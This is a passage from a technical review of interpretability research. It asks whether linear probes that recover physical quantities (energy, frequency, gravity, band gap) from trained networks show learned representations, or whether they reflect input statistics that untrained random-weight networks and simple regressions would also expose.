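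Such units are called random features, and Rahimi and Recht proposed them in 2007 as a cheap way to fit nonlinear functions. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, a preprint, state what they imply for probes. Take k quantities that are sufficiently smooth functions of the input, with R measuring how complicated they are, and random units whose output never exceeds K in size. Then

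d = kK²R² / (εδ)

units are enough for some linear readout to recover all k quantities with a total mean squared error of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. Halving the permitted error doubles the number of units. The theorem says only that a good readout exists. A ridge regression fitted to 200 trajectories may not find it.

A linear probe can recover momentum without the nonlinearity. A transformer's residual stream starts as an encoding of the input, and a random linear encoding with more components than there are inputs almost always lets a linear probe recover each input exactly. Normalisation layers complicate this, but an untrained transformer that receives velocities should still give a good momentum probe.

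Language researchers saw the same effect early. In 2018, Zhang and Bowman found that probes on recurrent networks with frozen random weights predicted grammatical properties surprisingly well, although the effect disappeared when the probes had less training data. A year later, Wieting and Kiela ran pretrained word vectors through random encoders and found that well-known trained sentence encoders did little better than these random encoders.

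### Running the probe in reverse

Kutluozen and colleagues tested the theorem in a simulation with fully known inputs. They drew pairs of numbers uniformly from a square and converted each pair into 256 cosines with random frequencies and phases, so that the network never received the pair itself. They fed the cosines to two versions of a two-layer ReLU network. They left one at its random weights and trained the other, together with a linear readout, to output the original pair. Ridge probes on the random version improved steadily with the network's width, and at about 100 units they recovered the pair almost perfectly, as they did from the trained version.

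To tell the two apart, Kutluozen and colleagues also ran a reverse probe, which predicts the activations from the quantity. Its R² is the share of the activations' total variance that the quantity explains. If one component of the activations equals the energy and 99 others of the same variance are unrelated to it, an ordinary probe has an R² of 1 but a reverse probe has an R² of 0.01.

At a width of 1,024, the ordinary probe scored 1.000 on both the trained and the random network. The reverse probe scored 0.996 on the trained network and about 0.2 on the random one. The two numbers accounted for practically all the variance in the trained network's activations, whereas in the random network they were one of many quantities that could be read out.

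The score of 0.996 depends on how the network was trained, as well as on whether it was trained at all. That network was trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, the reverse score was 0.786, although the ordinary probe did just as well. Kutluozen and colleagues suggest that the penalty matters because reading a quantity from a direction with little variance takes large readout weights. The network was also trained to output exactly the two numbers that the probe was meant to recover. A network trained to forecast positions has no comparable pressure to organise its activations around energy.

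For a single quantity such as energy, the reverse score also cannot exceed the share of variance along the activations' largest principal component. A low score may therefore mean only that the network represents many other things. Kutluozen and colleagues advise reporting the score as a fraction of this maximum.

Nor does a higher reverse score rule out simple statistics of the input. For blocks with ω = 1 and energies spread evenly from 0 to 1 joule, a layer that outputs only x² and v² gets a reverse score of one third for energy. (This follows from the formulas for the block and isn't a result from the preprint.)

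Real image networks sometimes score higher on the reverse probe when untrained than when trained. In dSprites, a dataset of simple artificial shapes, a linear probe recovered properties such as position and size better from the pretrained network DINOv3 (R² of 0.42) than from an untrained copy (0.16). But the reverse scores were 0.09 for the pretrained network and 0.61 for the untrained one. Kutluozen and colleagues point out that a few properties account for much of the variation between pixels in such plain images, so a random network that stays close to its input gets a high reverse score. In 3D Shapes, a similar dataset, the raw pixels had a reverse score of 0.84.

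### A tie in a molecule generator

The network SynFlowNet designs drug-like molecules by choosing one chemical reaction after another. In the preprint *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2026) probed a version trained to favour molecules with high drug-likeness scores. They fitted linear probes to the network's 256-number summaries of 32,054 molecules to predict eleven properties, including size, polarity and drug-likeness itself. The probes scored well, and control probes with shuffled labels scored at chance.

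The trained weights no longer existed, but the summaries did, and an untrained control needs only the architecture. A S and colleagues created the same network with random weights, ran the same molecules through it and repeated the probes. For every property, the untrained network's score was within 0.036 of the trained network's. The probe for drug-likeness had an R² of 0.581 on the untrained network and 0.586 on the trained one. For molecular size, the untrained network scored slightly higher.

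All eleven properties are functions of the molecule's graph, which the network receives as input. A linear regression on simple counts and structural fingerprints, without any network, reached 0.612 for drug-likeness. On a harder test with unfamiliar molecular frameworks, its score fell to 0.568, slightly below the trained network's. A S and colleagues warn against taking this gap as a sign of learned chemistry, because training had made almost no difference on the ordinary test. They add that they have not yet run the untrained network on the harder one.

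They conclude that linear probes for these properties are insensitive to whatever training changed, not that SynFlowNet learned nothing. The trained network generates high-scoring molecules that chemists could synthesise, and the untrained one cannot.

A tie between the trained and untrained networks is more informative when the probe's score had room to improve. The probe for size scored 0.996 on the trained network, so training could hardly have raised the score, and the tie would have occurred whether or not the network had learned about size. The same applies to the energy of a block when a probe on a random layer already reaches an R² close to 1. The tie for drug-likeness is more informative because that score had plenty of room to improve. Rewarding the network for drug-likeness did not make drug-likeness easier to read linearly from this layer. The network may still represent it elsewhere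 or in a nonlinear form. It may also track something more useful for choosing the next reaction, such as how good the molecules it can still reach are likely to be.

When a trained model only ties with a baseline, the cause can also be a weakness in the test. Svatko, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning for BioImaging*, compared microscopy models with untrained networks and with simple pixel statistics, such as the mean and standard deviation of each colour channel. In a considerable share of their tests, simple baselines like these did about as well as leading models. They suggest that models may be able to score well on such tests by using low-level cues instead of biological content.

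When probes score equally well on a trained and a random network, a harder test sometimes separates them. In Kutluozen and colleagues' simulation, probes on both networks scored 1.00 at one width when tested on points similar to those they were fitted to. When the probes were fitted to points near the centre of the square and tested on points further out, they scored 1.00 on the trained network with weight decay and 0.89 on the random one. Zhang and Bowman's result suggests that giving both probes fewer training examples may also work.

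### Crystals: where training helped and where it didn't

An interatomic potential predicts the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them. In the preprint *Out-of-training properties in frozen interatomic potential embeddings are decodable*, Stepurko and Laulainen (2026) probed two neural network potentials, ORB-v3 and UMA-S, for nine properties of 154,875 crystals. As controls, they probed the same networks with random weights and applied the same kind of probe, boosted decision trees, to 132 statistics of the crystal's chemical formula, which doesn't specify how the atoms are arranged.

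The table shows six of the nine properties. Energy above hull is the energy that a crystal could release by changing into the most stable materials with the same overall composition. Crystal system is one of seven symmetry classes. Its scores are macro-F1, and the scores for the other properties are R². The last column gives the range, across both networks, of the trained network's lead over its random-weight version at the same layer.

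| Property | Formula only | ORB-v3 | UMA-S | Lead over random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy above hull | 0.296 | 0.948 | 0.960 | 0.38 to 0.41 |
| Band gap | 0.698 | 0.890 | 0.907 | 0.27 to 0.30 |
| Crystal system | 0.520 | 0.622 | 0.817 | 0.19 to 0.21 |
| Density | 0.888 | 0.982 | 0.983 | 0.03 to 0.06 |
| Bulk modulus | 0.882 | 0.951 | 0.958 | 0.03 to 0.06 |
| Magnetic-moment density | 0.816 | 0.846 | 0.839 | 0.03 to 0.06 |

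Training clearly mattered for the first three properties but made little difference to the last three. The large gain for energy above hull is not surprising, because that property is closely related to what the networks learned to predict. The gain for band gap is more interesting, because band gap depends on the crystal's electrons and was not a training target. The trained networks' lead on band gap also grew with depth, while the random networks' scores stayed nearly flat across layers.

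Which control is stricter depends on the property. Subtracting the trained networks' leads from their scores gives random-network scores of 0.54 to 0.58 for energy above hull, far above the formula's 0.296, because even random layers pass on information about the arrangement of the atoms. For band gap, the random networks score 0.59 to 0.64, below the formula's 0.698. A researcher who ran only the random networks would credit the trained ones with a gain of almost 0.3 for band gap, but they beat the formula by about 0.2.

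Probing an untrained network can also reveal a flaw in the data. Some of UMA-S's activations change when the whole crystal rotates. A probe on these activations in the random-weight version scored 0.85 for crystal system, higher than the trained network's 0.817 in the table. When Stepurko and Laulainen rotated the test crystals at random, the probe's score fell to 0.32. The probe had relied on the orientation in which the database stores its crystals. The table's crystal-system figures for UMA-S use only activations that rotation leaves unchanged.

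### Setting up the comparison

The choice of layer can change whether training appears to help. For crystal system, the best layer of trained ORB-v3 scored 0.622, while the same layer of the random version scored 0.43 and the random version's own best layer scored 0.68. The trained network therefore scored 0.19 higher or 0.06 lower than the random one, depending on which random layer is used. Using the trained network's best layer for both versions shows what training did to that layer, but it gives the trained network an advantage because only its layers were searched. If the claim is that training makes a quantity more accessible in the network as a whole, the same search on validation data should pick the best layer of each version.

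The ridge penalty can also create a gap between trained and untrained networks. Kutluozen and colleagues probed DINOv3 for the positions of people and animals in computer-drawn scenes. With the same fixed penalty for both networks, the trained one scored 0.88 and the untrained one 0.33. But the untrained activations had 14 to 29 times less total variance, so the probe needed larger weights, which ridge penalizes more heavily. When cross-validation chose the penalty separately for each network, the scores were 0.91 and 0.66, so more than half of the original gap came from the shared penalty.

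Random weights differ from one draw to the next, so it is better to probe several untrained networks than one. A S and colleagues repeated their probes with different splits of the data but used a single random network, which they list as a limitation. Using only one hardly weakens their conclusion, but it would matter much more for a claim that training had raised a probe's score by 0.02.

Batch normalisation rescales activations using averages stored during training, so a random-weight version of a network that contains it needs some values for these averages. Copying them from the trained network would keep part of the training, and recomputing them from the test images would let the control learn from the data. Kutluozen and colleagues kept the untrained defaults in ResNet-50, their only network with batch normalisation, and excluded it from their counts. The random ResNet-50 recovered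 positions in the drawn scenes slightly better than the trained one (0.95 against 0.93).

Many systems also include separately trained parts. Wieting and Kiela's random encoders worked on pretrained word vectors, and a video generator usually works on frames compressed by a separately trained encoder. If researchers randomise only the main network, the "untrained" score still reflects what those other parts learned, so the comparison measures only what training the main network added. Randomising every part instead measures what training the whole system added. Researchers should therefore state which parts kept their trained weights.

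### Beating random weights without adding to the input

Suppose one component of a trained forecaster's activations encodes the variance of the positions, and all the springs share one frequency. A probe needs only a few trajectories to learn to read the energy from that component. In an untrained copy, the same information is scattered over thousands of mixed components, and a probe fitted to 200 trajectories might reach an R² of only 0.8. The trained network's R² would then be 0.2 higher, even though a regression on the variance of the positions in the input window would reach an R² of 1 without any network.

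The image networks gave similar results. The table gives the R² of linear probes for image properties such as object positions. The pixel regression used images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels.

| Images | Untrained DINOv3 | Trained DINOv3 | Raw pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn scenes | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.995 |
| dSprites | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 3D Shapes | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.998 |
| MPI3D | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.64 |

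For the drawn scenes, Kutluozen and colleagues correctly credit pretraining with the improvement over the untrained network. The trained network kept more of the position information in linear form than random layers did, but it still lost some, since the positions were even easier to read from the pixels. However, the pixel regression had four times as many inputs as the probes on DINOv3 (3,072 against 768).

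Crystal system is similar. Training raised the score by about 0.2, but the database derives the label from the atoms' positions, which the network receives, so a program that looks for symmetries could compute it without a network. For density, a small network that Stepurko and Laulainen trained from scratch on 20,000 crystals reached an R² of 0.996, whereas the probes reached 0.93 and 0.92 with the same number of labels. The domain label in the audit of Toto is another similar case.

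The MPI3D row, which uses realistic images of a single object, is the only one in which trained DINOv3 beats both its untrained copy and a linear regression on the pixels. Its lead over the pixel regression is 0.21, but a nonlinear model trained on the same images might well close that gap.

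## Do transformers that forecast springs and pendulums represent energy and frequency?

Song, Bae and colleagues (*Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning*), Kantamneni and colleagues, and Liao and Cao all looked for physical quantities inside networks that forecast springs or pendulums. None of them regressed those quantities on the input or probed an untrained copy of the network. How much this matters depends on what each group claims.

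| Study | Network | Input | Quantity | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Qwen3-14B, a pretrained language model | Positions of three masses, written as text | Energy | Random values, the third mass's motion, failed forecasts |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | 25 small transformers | Positions and velocities of one block | Matrices that depend on frequency and time step | Reverse probes, interventions, artificial activations |
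| Liao and Cao | Small networks, mostly for single systems | Mostly the full present state | Energy and other conserved quantities | Interventions, random directions, shuffled labels |

### A language model and three masses

Song and colleagues simulated three masses in a line, joined by two springs, and asked Qwen3-14B to continue the motion. The prompt describes the task in words and then lists the three positions at each time step, for 32 to 512 steps. The model then forecasts the third mass's position for the next 32 steps, receiving the true positions of the first two masses at each step. Its forecasts improved with longer prompts.

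Song and colleagues recorded the residual stream at every forecast step, at the separator just before the third position, in 11 of the model's blocks. Rather than fitting a probe, they calculated the absolute correlation between energy and each individual component of the stream, over all trajectories and time steps, and plotted the 30 highest values in each block. They give no numbers for these correlations in the text, but describe them as stronger with longer prompts. They also report that the correlation with a related quantity, kinetic minus potential energy, is weak in the early blocks, grows towards the middle and then levels off or falls slightly.

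Both trends would also appear if the model only carried simple statistics of its input. At the separator, the residual stream starts out as the separator's encoding, which is the same in every trajectory. Attention must bring in the numbers from earlier positions, so any statistic of those numbers will be missing at the start and appear with depth. A prompt of 32 steps of 0.1 covers only 3.2 units of time, which may be less than one period. Estimates of frequencies and averages become more reliable over a longer window, however they are calculated.

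The first version of the preprint used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation vector as a longer list of features, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector from the list. Song and colleagues searched 10,240 features, about twice the number of components in the stream, for correlations with energy. They moved this analysis to the supplement in the revised version, explaining that the rebuilt vector is never exact and that small errors can change the digits the model writes. They add that the physical information may already be fairly well separated in the raw components.

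The first version also included an argument that the features reflect real energy and do not merely match its numerical value. Features that correlated with total energy also tended to correlate more with kinetic and potential energy than with random values. But trajectories with more total energy have, on average, more kinetic and more potential energy, while random values are unrelated to total energy. Any feature that rises with total energy, for whatever reason, will therefore tend to show the same pattern.

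### The controls for the language model

One control replaces the energy with random values on the same scale, but the preprint does not specify whether each trajectory or each time step got its own value. Song and colleagues calculated the correlations separately for 20 trajectories with good forecasts and 20 with failed ones, so each group has only 20 different energies. If the components were constant within trajectories, chance alone would typically give the best of 5,000 components a correlation of 0.75, and the thirtieth-best about 0.6, by the earlier calculation. A control with a new random value at every step would reach only about 0.15.

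Another comparison is with the third mass's position and velocity and their squares, which describe one mass at one instant. A component that summarized the whole window, such as how fast the masses oscillate, would correlate with energy across trajectories but hardly at all with the third mass's position at any given step. A higher correlation with energy than with these quantities is therefore not evidence that the component represents energy rather than a simpler summary.

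The failed forecasts serve as another control group, but a weaker energy signal in their activations would not show that the signal comes from what the model has learned about the motion. The successful and failed forecasts cover different trajectories, whose energies may be spread differently. The model also takes its own predicted values for the third mass as input, so after a few steps of a failed forecast its window contains wrong positions. A regression on that window alone would also predict the energy less well.

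### Energy that isn't in the prompt

Input baselines usually threaten a claim like this because the input determines the energy. Here the input determines it only in part. The first mass obeys

m₁ × acceleration = k₁(x₂ − x₁ − l₁)

where k₁ is the stiffness of the first spring and l₁ its natural length. As with a single block, doubling every mass and every stiffness leaves the motion unchanged but doubles the energy, because the factor cancels from this equation and from those for the other masses. Since Song and colleagues drew the masses and stiffnesses at random for each trajectory, the same list of positions is compatible with many energies. Ratios such as k₁/m₁ can be calculated from the positions, but the overall factor can't.

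The way they wrote the numbers removes more. Before putting the positions into the prompt, they rescaled each mass's series separately, in two steps:

1. Subtract an offset, which is the series' minimum less 0.3 times its range.
2. Divide by the 99th percentile of the result.

After rescaling, every series runs from about 0.23 to about 1, whatever its original amplitude. Suppose the masses in one run of a chain start ten times further from their resting points, and move ten times faster, than in another run of the same chain. The energy of oscillation is then 100 times greater, but the two prompts are the same apart from rounding, as long as the masses don't pass through each other.

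The prompt thus contains neither the overall mass nor the overall amplitude. It still contains the frequencies, the phases and, on clean data, the relative amplitudes of the three masses, which can be inferred from how strongly the masses accelerate each other. This information is enough to produce a correlation with energy. For a single block of unit mass with Kantamneni and colleagues' sampling ranges, ω² alone has a correlation of 0.53 with the energy, and a regression can estimate ω² from how much the rescaled numbers typically change between steps. The correlation for three masses depends on how their properties are sampled, but a component that correlates moderately with energy may represent only a frequency. A correlation close to 1 would be higher than the prompt allows, which would suggest that it came from chance or a fault in the experiment.

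### Does attribution show that the signal is not copied?

Song and colleagues used gradients to estimate, at each layer, how much each direction in the residual stream contributes to the number the model predicts. Directions that correlated more strongly with energy also contributed more. Directions correlated with displacement did not show this pattern, even though displacement can be read directly from the prompt. Song and colleagues therefore suggest that the energy signal is not "merely numerical information copied from the input".

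Gradients are evidence about whether the model uses a direction, but not about how the information in that direction arose. A forecast of an oscillation depends on its frequency, so a direction that carries the frequency should receive a high attribution, and it would also correlate with energy. We would therefore expect the same result from a model that estimates how fast the masses oscillate and has no representation of energy. Such a model would be doing more than copying numbers, but a few lines of code can estimate a frequency from the same prompt, and doing so is a much smaller achievement than finding a conserved quantity.

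The comparison with displacement is also less clear than it seems. Song and colleagues took the activations just before the third position, and their notation implies that they paired them with the displacement at the same step. If so, that displacement is the number the model is about to output and is not yet in the prompt, although the previous value is close to it. Directions that track this number should matter for the output, yet they received no extra attribution. The model may spread the answer over many directions, each weakly correlated with it, or this attribution method may be a poor guide to what the model uses.

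In the first version, Song and colleagues deleted the features most correlated with energy, and the forecasts became worse. This is more direct evidence that the model uses energy, but deleting a feature that encoded frequency would also make the forecasts worse.

### Four criteria for a method of calculation

Kantamneni and colleagues asked which method a small transformer uses to calculate the next state of a block on a spring. Their networks had one to five layers, a hidden state of 2 to 32 components, one attention head and no normalisation. *How Do Transformers Model Physics?* (Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark, 2024), the journal version of the same work, adds that the numbers entered the networks directly, without a token embedding, so an input baseline would start from the same numbers as the network.

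Without friction, each state follows from the previous one by

x(t+1) = cos(ωΔt) x(t) + [sin(ωΔt)/ω] v(t)

v(t+1) = −ω sin(ωΔt) x(t) + cos(ωΔt) v(t)

The four coefficients form a 2 × 2 matrix called the matrix exponential. A network that applied it would make exact forecasts for any time step. Kantamneni and colleagues compared this method with two approximations. A Taylor expansion adds up powers of a simpler matrix, which contains Δt and −ω²Δt. A linear multistep method combines several earlier states with their rates of change. Both approximations are accurate only for short time steps, but those in the data go up to a full period. A network using one of these methods would have to compute the method's matrices as intermediates to produce its forecast.

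They propose four criteria for deciding whether a network uses a method:

1. The intermediate can be predicted from the hidden states.
2. Networks that encode the intermediate better also forecast better.
3. The intermediate explains almost all the variance of some hidden state. This is a reverse probe.
4. Changing the intermediate in the hidden states changes the output in the way the method predicts.

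They call the first two criteria correlational, the third weak causal evidence and the fourth strong causal evidence. They had developed the criteria on the simpler task of continuing y = wx from examples, where they tried to make every network behave as if w were 0.5. This worked in 4 of 25 networks, partly worked in 5 and failed in 16, even though the larger networks mostly encoded w well, so criterion 4 is much harder to satisfy than criterion 1.

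They applied criterion 4 to the oscillator in two ways. First, they replaced a hidden state with the reverse probe's prediction of it from the intermediate, and checked whether the network could still forecast. Then they changed the time step or the frequency in the intermediate, regenerated the hidden state, and checked whether the network forecast as if the block had the new values.

The table gives their results for undamped and then damped blocks. The first and third rows show the best value, the second shows the correlation between encoding and performance, and the fourth shows the share of networks that still did better than guessing after the replacement. They report no intervention score for damped blocks.

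| Criterion | Linear multistep | Taylor expansion | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intermediate encoded | 0.66 / 0.51 | 0.67 / 0.25 | 0.84 / 0.54 |
| 2. Encoding tied to performance | 0.73 / 0.44 | 0.74 / 0.39 | 0.89 / 0.44 |
| 3. Variance of hidden state explained | 0.42 / 0.15 | 0.53 / 0.11 | 0.78 / 0.16 |
| 4. Replacement beats guessing | 0.44 / – | 0.44 / – | 0.72 / – |

The matrix exponential scores best on nearly every measure, and forecasts made after its replacement were an order of magnitude better than those for the other two methods. To explain the other methods' scores, Kantamneni and colleagues probed artificial hidden states built from the matrix exponential alone. The other methods' intermediates scored about as well there as in the real networks, so they may be byproducts of the matrix exponential. Kantamneni and colleagues conclude that the networks likely use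 the matrix exponential for undamped blocks, perhaps together with other methods.

### Which explanations the criteria exclude

The study's only baseline guesses the mean of the dataset. A regression on the input would have been easy to add. All three matrices are functions of ω and Δt, and within each window the same four coefficients relate each state to the next. Regressing each state on the previous one, separately in each window, gives these coefficients. The data contain no noise, so three successive states are generally enough, and this baseline would have an R² of 1 for every entry of all three matrices. A linear regression on the raw window would have an R² of 0, by the sign-reversal argument.

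The network's best score for the matrix exponential, 0.84, lies between these two figures. It shows only that something between the input and the probe multiplied readings together, which a layer with random weights can also do to some extent. Testing an untrained transformer of the same size would show how much of the 0.84 comes from training.

Some of the correlation between encoding and performance in the second criterion could come from width alone, because larger networks both forecast better and give the probe more numbers to work with. A hidden state with 32 components can linearly encode the three different coefficients of the matrix exponential, but one with two components can't. If untrained networks of the same widths showed the same rise in probe scores, the criterion would add little evidence.

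Criterion 3 is more useful for testing whether the probe only reads the input. If a hidden state contained only x and v, the matrix would explain none of its variance, because for any given ω and Δt each state and its opposite are equally likely and average to zero. The hidden state with a reverse score of 0.78 therefore can't be a mere copy of the input, and most of its variance must depend on the frequency and the time step. Random layers are also a less likely explanation, since the random network in Kutluozen and colleagues' simulation had a reverse score of only about 0.2, though for a different task.

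However, neither the criterion nor the replacement test singles out one function of these two numbers. In 11 of the 25 networks, hidden states rebuilt from the Taylor or multistep matrices still gave better forecasts than guessing the dataset's mean, although Kantamneni and colleagues suspect that the networks use neither method. The three matrices carry overlapping information, so a hidden state built from the wrong one can be roughly right, and beating the mean is a lenient standard.

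The paper leaves out one exact method, the rule for three consecutive readings, which holds for velocity as well as position. A network that used this rule would need only cos(ωΔt), one of the coefficients in the matrix exponential. It would therefore encode part of the matrix, and changing the time step in the matrix would change its forecasts. So it could do quite well on all four criteria without using the matrix exponential, the method the paper attributes to its networks. The interventions are still good evidence that the networks use some function of frequency and time step, which a probe with an R² of 0.84 could not show, with or without an input baseline.

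For damped blocks, this evidence is much weaker. The best score for encoding the matrix exponential falls to 0.54, and all three intermediates together explain less than a quarter of the variance in the hidden states. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest several reasons:

- the networks may use a method that isn't on the list;
- decay towards zero makes forecasting easier, so a less precise method may be enough;
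- the matrices contain more numbers that vary between trajectories.

Three successive input states still determine the matrix exponential of a damped block, so the window has not become less informative. The fall from 0.84 to 0.54 must therefore come from the networks or the probes.

### A pendulum, a wave and a bottleneck

The pendulum network from which Liao and Cao decoded energy with an R² of 1.00 received the pendulum's angle and angular velocity. With g for the strength of gravity, the energy is

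E = ½ × (angular velocity)² − g × cos(angle)

so a regression on the squared velocity and the cosine of the angle would do equally well without the network. A layer of random units might also come close, since it would only have to produce smooth functions of two numbers. The score of 1.00 is therefore almost no evidence about what the network learned. It doesn't damage Liao and Cao's case, because they use the score to argue that decodability is a poor measure of whether a network uses a quantity.

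Their low scores are more informative. For the pendulum, they also trained a version with a bottleneck layer of only two numbers. A linear probe for energy on that layer reached an R² of only about 0.003. Liao and Cao attribute this to the bottleneck storing the state and not the energy. By the sign-reversal argument, we should expect a score this low even if the two numbers completely determine the energy.

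The other low score, 0.13, is for the network that forecasts a wave. Liao and Cao suggest that this network never computes the energy because the forecast doesn't require it. The wave equation is linear, so the next state is a weighted sum of the numbers in the present one. A network can forecast it without squaring anything, and a linear probe would be unable to read the energy from a layer that acted almost linearly.

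This can't be the whole explanation, because another of the paper's systems, an electrical circuit with a coil and a capacitor, also has a linear equation, and the probe scored 0.99 on it. But the circuit's state has only two numbers, while the wave's has 32. Ordinary nonlinear units tend to produce the squares of two numbers as a side effect, but the wave's energy is a sum of many squares, and a hidden layer of limited size may not provide them all. Whatever the cause, a linear probe can recover energy only if something has already put it in a suitable form, even if that is just a random layer.

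Liao and Cao repeated their pendulum intervention with a recurrent network and a transformer that received a short history of the pendulum instead of a single state. Again, the forecast did not follow the substituted energy. Energy was linearly decodable from both networks at 0.98, but the correlation between the substituted energy and the change in the forecast was 0.02. The correlation was also 0.02 for the angular momentum of a particle circling a centre. In Poseidon-B, a pretrained model of fluid flow with 158 million parameters, kinetic energy was decodable at 0.92 and the correlation was 0.06. In each case, a new output trained on the frozen features to give the conserved quantity, or something equivalent to it, did respond to the substitution. This confirms that the overwritten direction carried usable information, but not that the forecaster used it.

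The preprint has some errors, so its individual figures need to be read with care. Its summary table lists the wave's energy as decodable at 0.99, but that figure matches the result for the network trained to output the energy, not the forecaster. Intervening on the forecaster's energy direction can't reveal much if that direction barely encoded the energy. The preprint also reports an impossible correlation of −1.02 for the momentum of two masses on a spring. Neither error affects the pendulum result, which is based on ten training runs.

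### Comparisons that would settle the claims

A test of the language model should compare its activations with the numbers in the prompt. It would use several hundred simulated trajectories per group instead of 20, and fit two regressions on the same training trajectories. One would predict energy from the activations, and the other from features of the rescaled and rounded positions, such as the main frequencies, the relative amplitudes and the average change from step to step. A third regression would use activations from Qwen3-14B with random weights. If the features predicted energy as well as the activations did on held-out trajectories, the evidence that the model represents energy would only be evidence that it represents frequencies. If the activations clearly did better than both the features and the random-weights model, that would support the claim that the model had made energy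 more accessible.

The probe's target should also change, to the energy divided by the first mass and by the square of that mass's scaling factor. On clean data, the rescaled positions determine this reduced energy. The model could in principle compute it, so a low probe score would be informative. The original energy could then serve as a check, because no probe should predict it better than the prompt allows.

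For the small transformers, an input regression can't distinguish the matrix exponential from the rule for three consecutive readings, because the input window determines the intermediates of both. An intervention could distinguish them. Kantamneni and colleagues intervened by changing the time step, the frequency or both. Doubling ω and halving Δt leaves cos(ωΔt) the same but changes the other two coefficients of the matrix exponential. For the earlier block with ω = 2, Δt = 0.1 and an amplitude of 0.5, the true velocity in the third state is −0.39. After the intervention, a network that uses the matrix exponential should forecast −0.58 for that velocity, while one that uses the three-reading rule should still forecast −0.39. Untrained transformers of the same 25 sizes would show how far the first two criteria depend on training.

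Liao and Cao do not compare their trained networks with untrained ones of the same width. If an untrained pendulum network also gave an R² near 1, training would not explain the score. For the wave network, an untrained score near 0.13 would mean that the layer was never wide enough to make the energy linearly decodable. A much higher untrained score would mean that training had made the energy harder to decode linearly. Kutluozen and colleagues' reverse scores suggest that this can happen to a quantity that dominates a random network's activations.

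## Do video models hold speed, momentum and gravity beyond what their input shows?

Unlike the oscillator studies, Kneifl and colleagues' study of video generators includes a regression on the input. They conclude that the models construct physical information, but whether the regression supports this depends on how much of the input it could use.

### How a video generator works on noise

A video diffusion model learns to remove noise from a compressed version of a clip. A separately trained encoder first turns the clip into a smaller array of numbers, called the latent. In the three models that Kneifl and colleagues studied, the encoder compresses the first frame on its own and each later group of four frames together, so 81 frames become 21 latent frames. It also reduces height and width by a factor of eight. In training, the developers mix the latent with random noise, and a transformer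 receives the mixture as tokens and learns to predict what to remove. To generate a video, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, and a decoder turns the result back into frames. The versions they studied also receive the clip's noise-free first frame, which shows the ball but not how it will move.

For the probes, Kneifl and colleagues added noise to the latents of their simulated videos instead of having the models generate anything. They used six noise levels, given in decibels (dB). At −40 dB the noise is about 100 times as large as the signal, at 0 dB the two are equal, and at +16 dB the signal is about six times as large as the noise.

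### Activations against the noised latent

The models were Wan 2.1, CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0. The physical quantities came from three simulated scenarios. A rolling ball gave speed and direction. Colliding balls gave total momentum and the approach angle, which is the angle between their velocities before contact. A projectile gave the launch angle and the strength of gravity, which varied from video to video.

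The input baseline receives the noised latent joined with the latent of the clean first frame. Both the baseline and the activation probe use an average over a disk around the ball, and also over time if the quantity is constant during the clip.

At −40 dB, the baseline was at chance for every quantity, while probes on the activations could already read the rolling ball's speed and direction, although Open-Sora needed much cleaner input than the other two models before its scores rose. For the rolling ball, the gap between the probes and the baseline narrowed as the noise fell. At 0 dB, the probes beat the baseline by only 0.13 to 0.14 in R² for speed, and in Open-Sora they did not beat it for direction.

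For gravity and launch angle, the activations still led by 0.40 to 0.69 in all three models, even at +16 dB. For the approach angle, they led by 0.47 in Wan and 0.30 in CogVideoX, but Open-Sora failed, with a difference of −0.05.

Kneifl and colleagues base their conclusion on the early scores and the lasting gaps. They also write that even the clean latent does not reveal gravity. But the model's decoder can turn the clean latent back into the video, and anyone can measure the ball's fall in it. The baseline shows only that a linear regression could not recover gravity from one particular summary of the latent.

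### What averaging removes

The effect of averaging is easiest to see for the ball's radius, which is a matter of geometry rather than physics. The table gives scores for Wan at 0 dB, with averages over the disk and over the whole frame. The baseline figures are the reported scores minus the reported gaps.

| Quantity | Disk: activations | Disk: baseline | Whole frame: activations | Whole frame: baseline |
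|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radius of rolling ball | 0.99 | 0.31 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Speed of rolling ball | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.25 |
| Momentum of rolling ball | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Gravity | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Launch angle | 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Approach angle | 0.54 | −0.05 | 0.33 | −0.01 |

The clean first frame shows the ball's radius, yet the disk baseline scores only 0.31. The disk's radius is always 1.5 times the ball's, so the ball fills about 44% of the disk at any size, and the average over the disk hardly changes with the radius. The average over the whole frame does change with the radius, and a baseline that uses it scores 0.94. If we applied Kneifl and colleagues' argument about gravity to the disk figures, we would conclude that Wan constructs the ball's radius.

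The same problem affects momentum. Every ball has the same density, so its mass follows from its radius, and a baseline without information about the radius also lacks the mass. Kneifl and colleagues kept the density the same because otherwise the video would not determine the momentum. With the disk, the activations lead the baseline by 0.45 for momentum. The lead is 0.17 if the baseline, like the probe, can use whichever average works better.

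For gravity, the main loss comes from averaging over time. Write z(t) for the height of the projectile and T for the length of the clip. Its height at the start, middle and end gives gravity exactly:

g = 4 × [2z(T/2) − z(0) − z(T)] / T²

This is a weighted sum, so a linear regression on the three heights would have an R² of 1. But the sum needs a positive weight for the middle of the flight and negative weights for the two ends, and an average over time weights every frame equally. If the averaged latent perfectly encoded the ball's average vertical velocity and nothing else, a linear regression could reach an R² of only 0.53 with the ranges from which Kneifl and colleagues drew gravity and launch speed. This is because a slow launch and strong gravity both lower the average velocity. The 0.53 figure follows from the sampling ranges and isn't in the preprint. The actual baseline scored between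 0.21 and 0.30 at 0 dB.

Keeping the frames separate wouldn't be enough for the approach angle. Rotating a whole collision by 180 degrees reverses every velocity but leaves the angle between them unchanged. By the sign-reversal argument, a linear regression on perfectly measured velocities would therefore score zero, about what the baseline scores. The launch angle has a milder form of the problem because half the balls fly left and half fly right.

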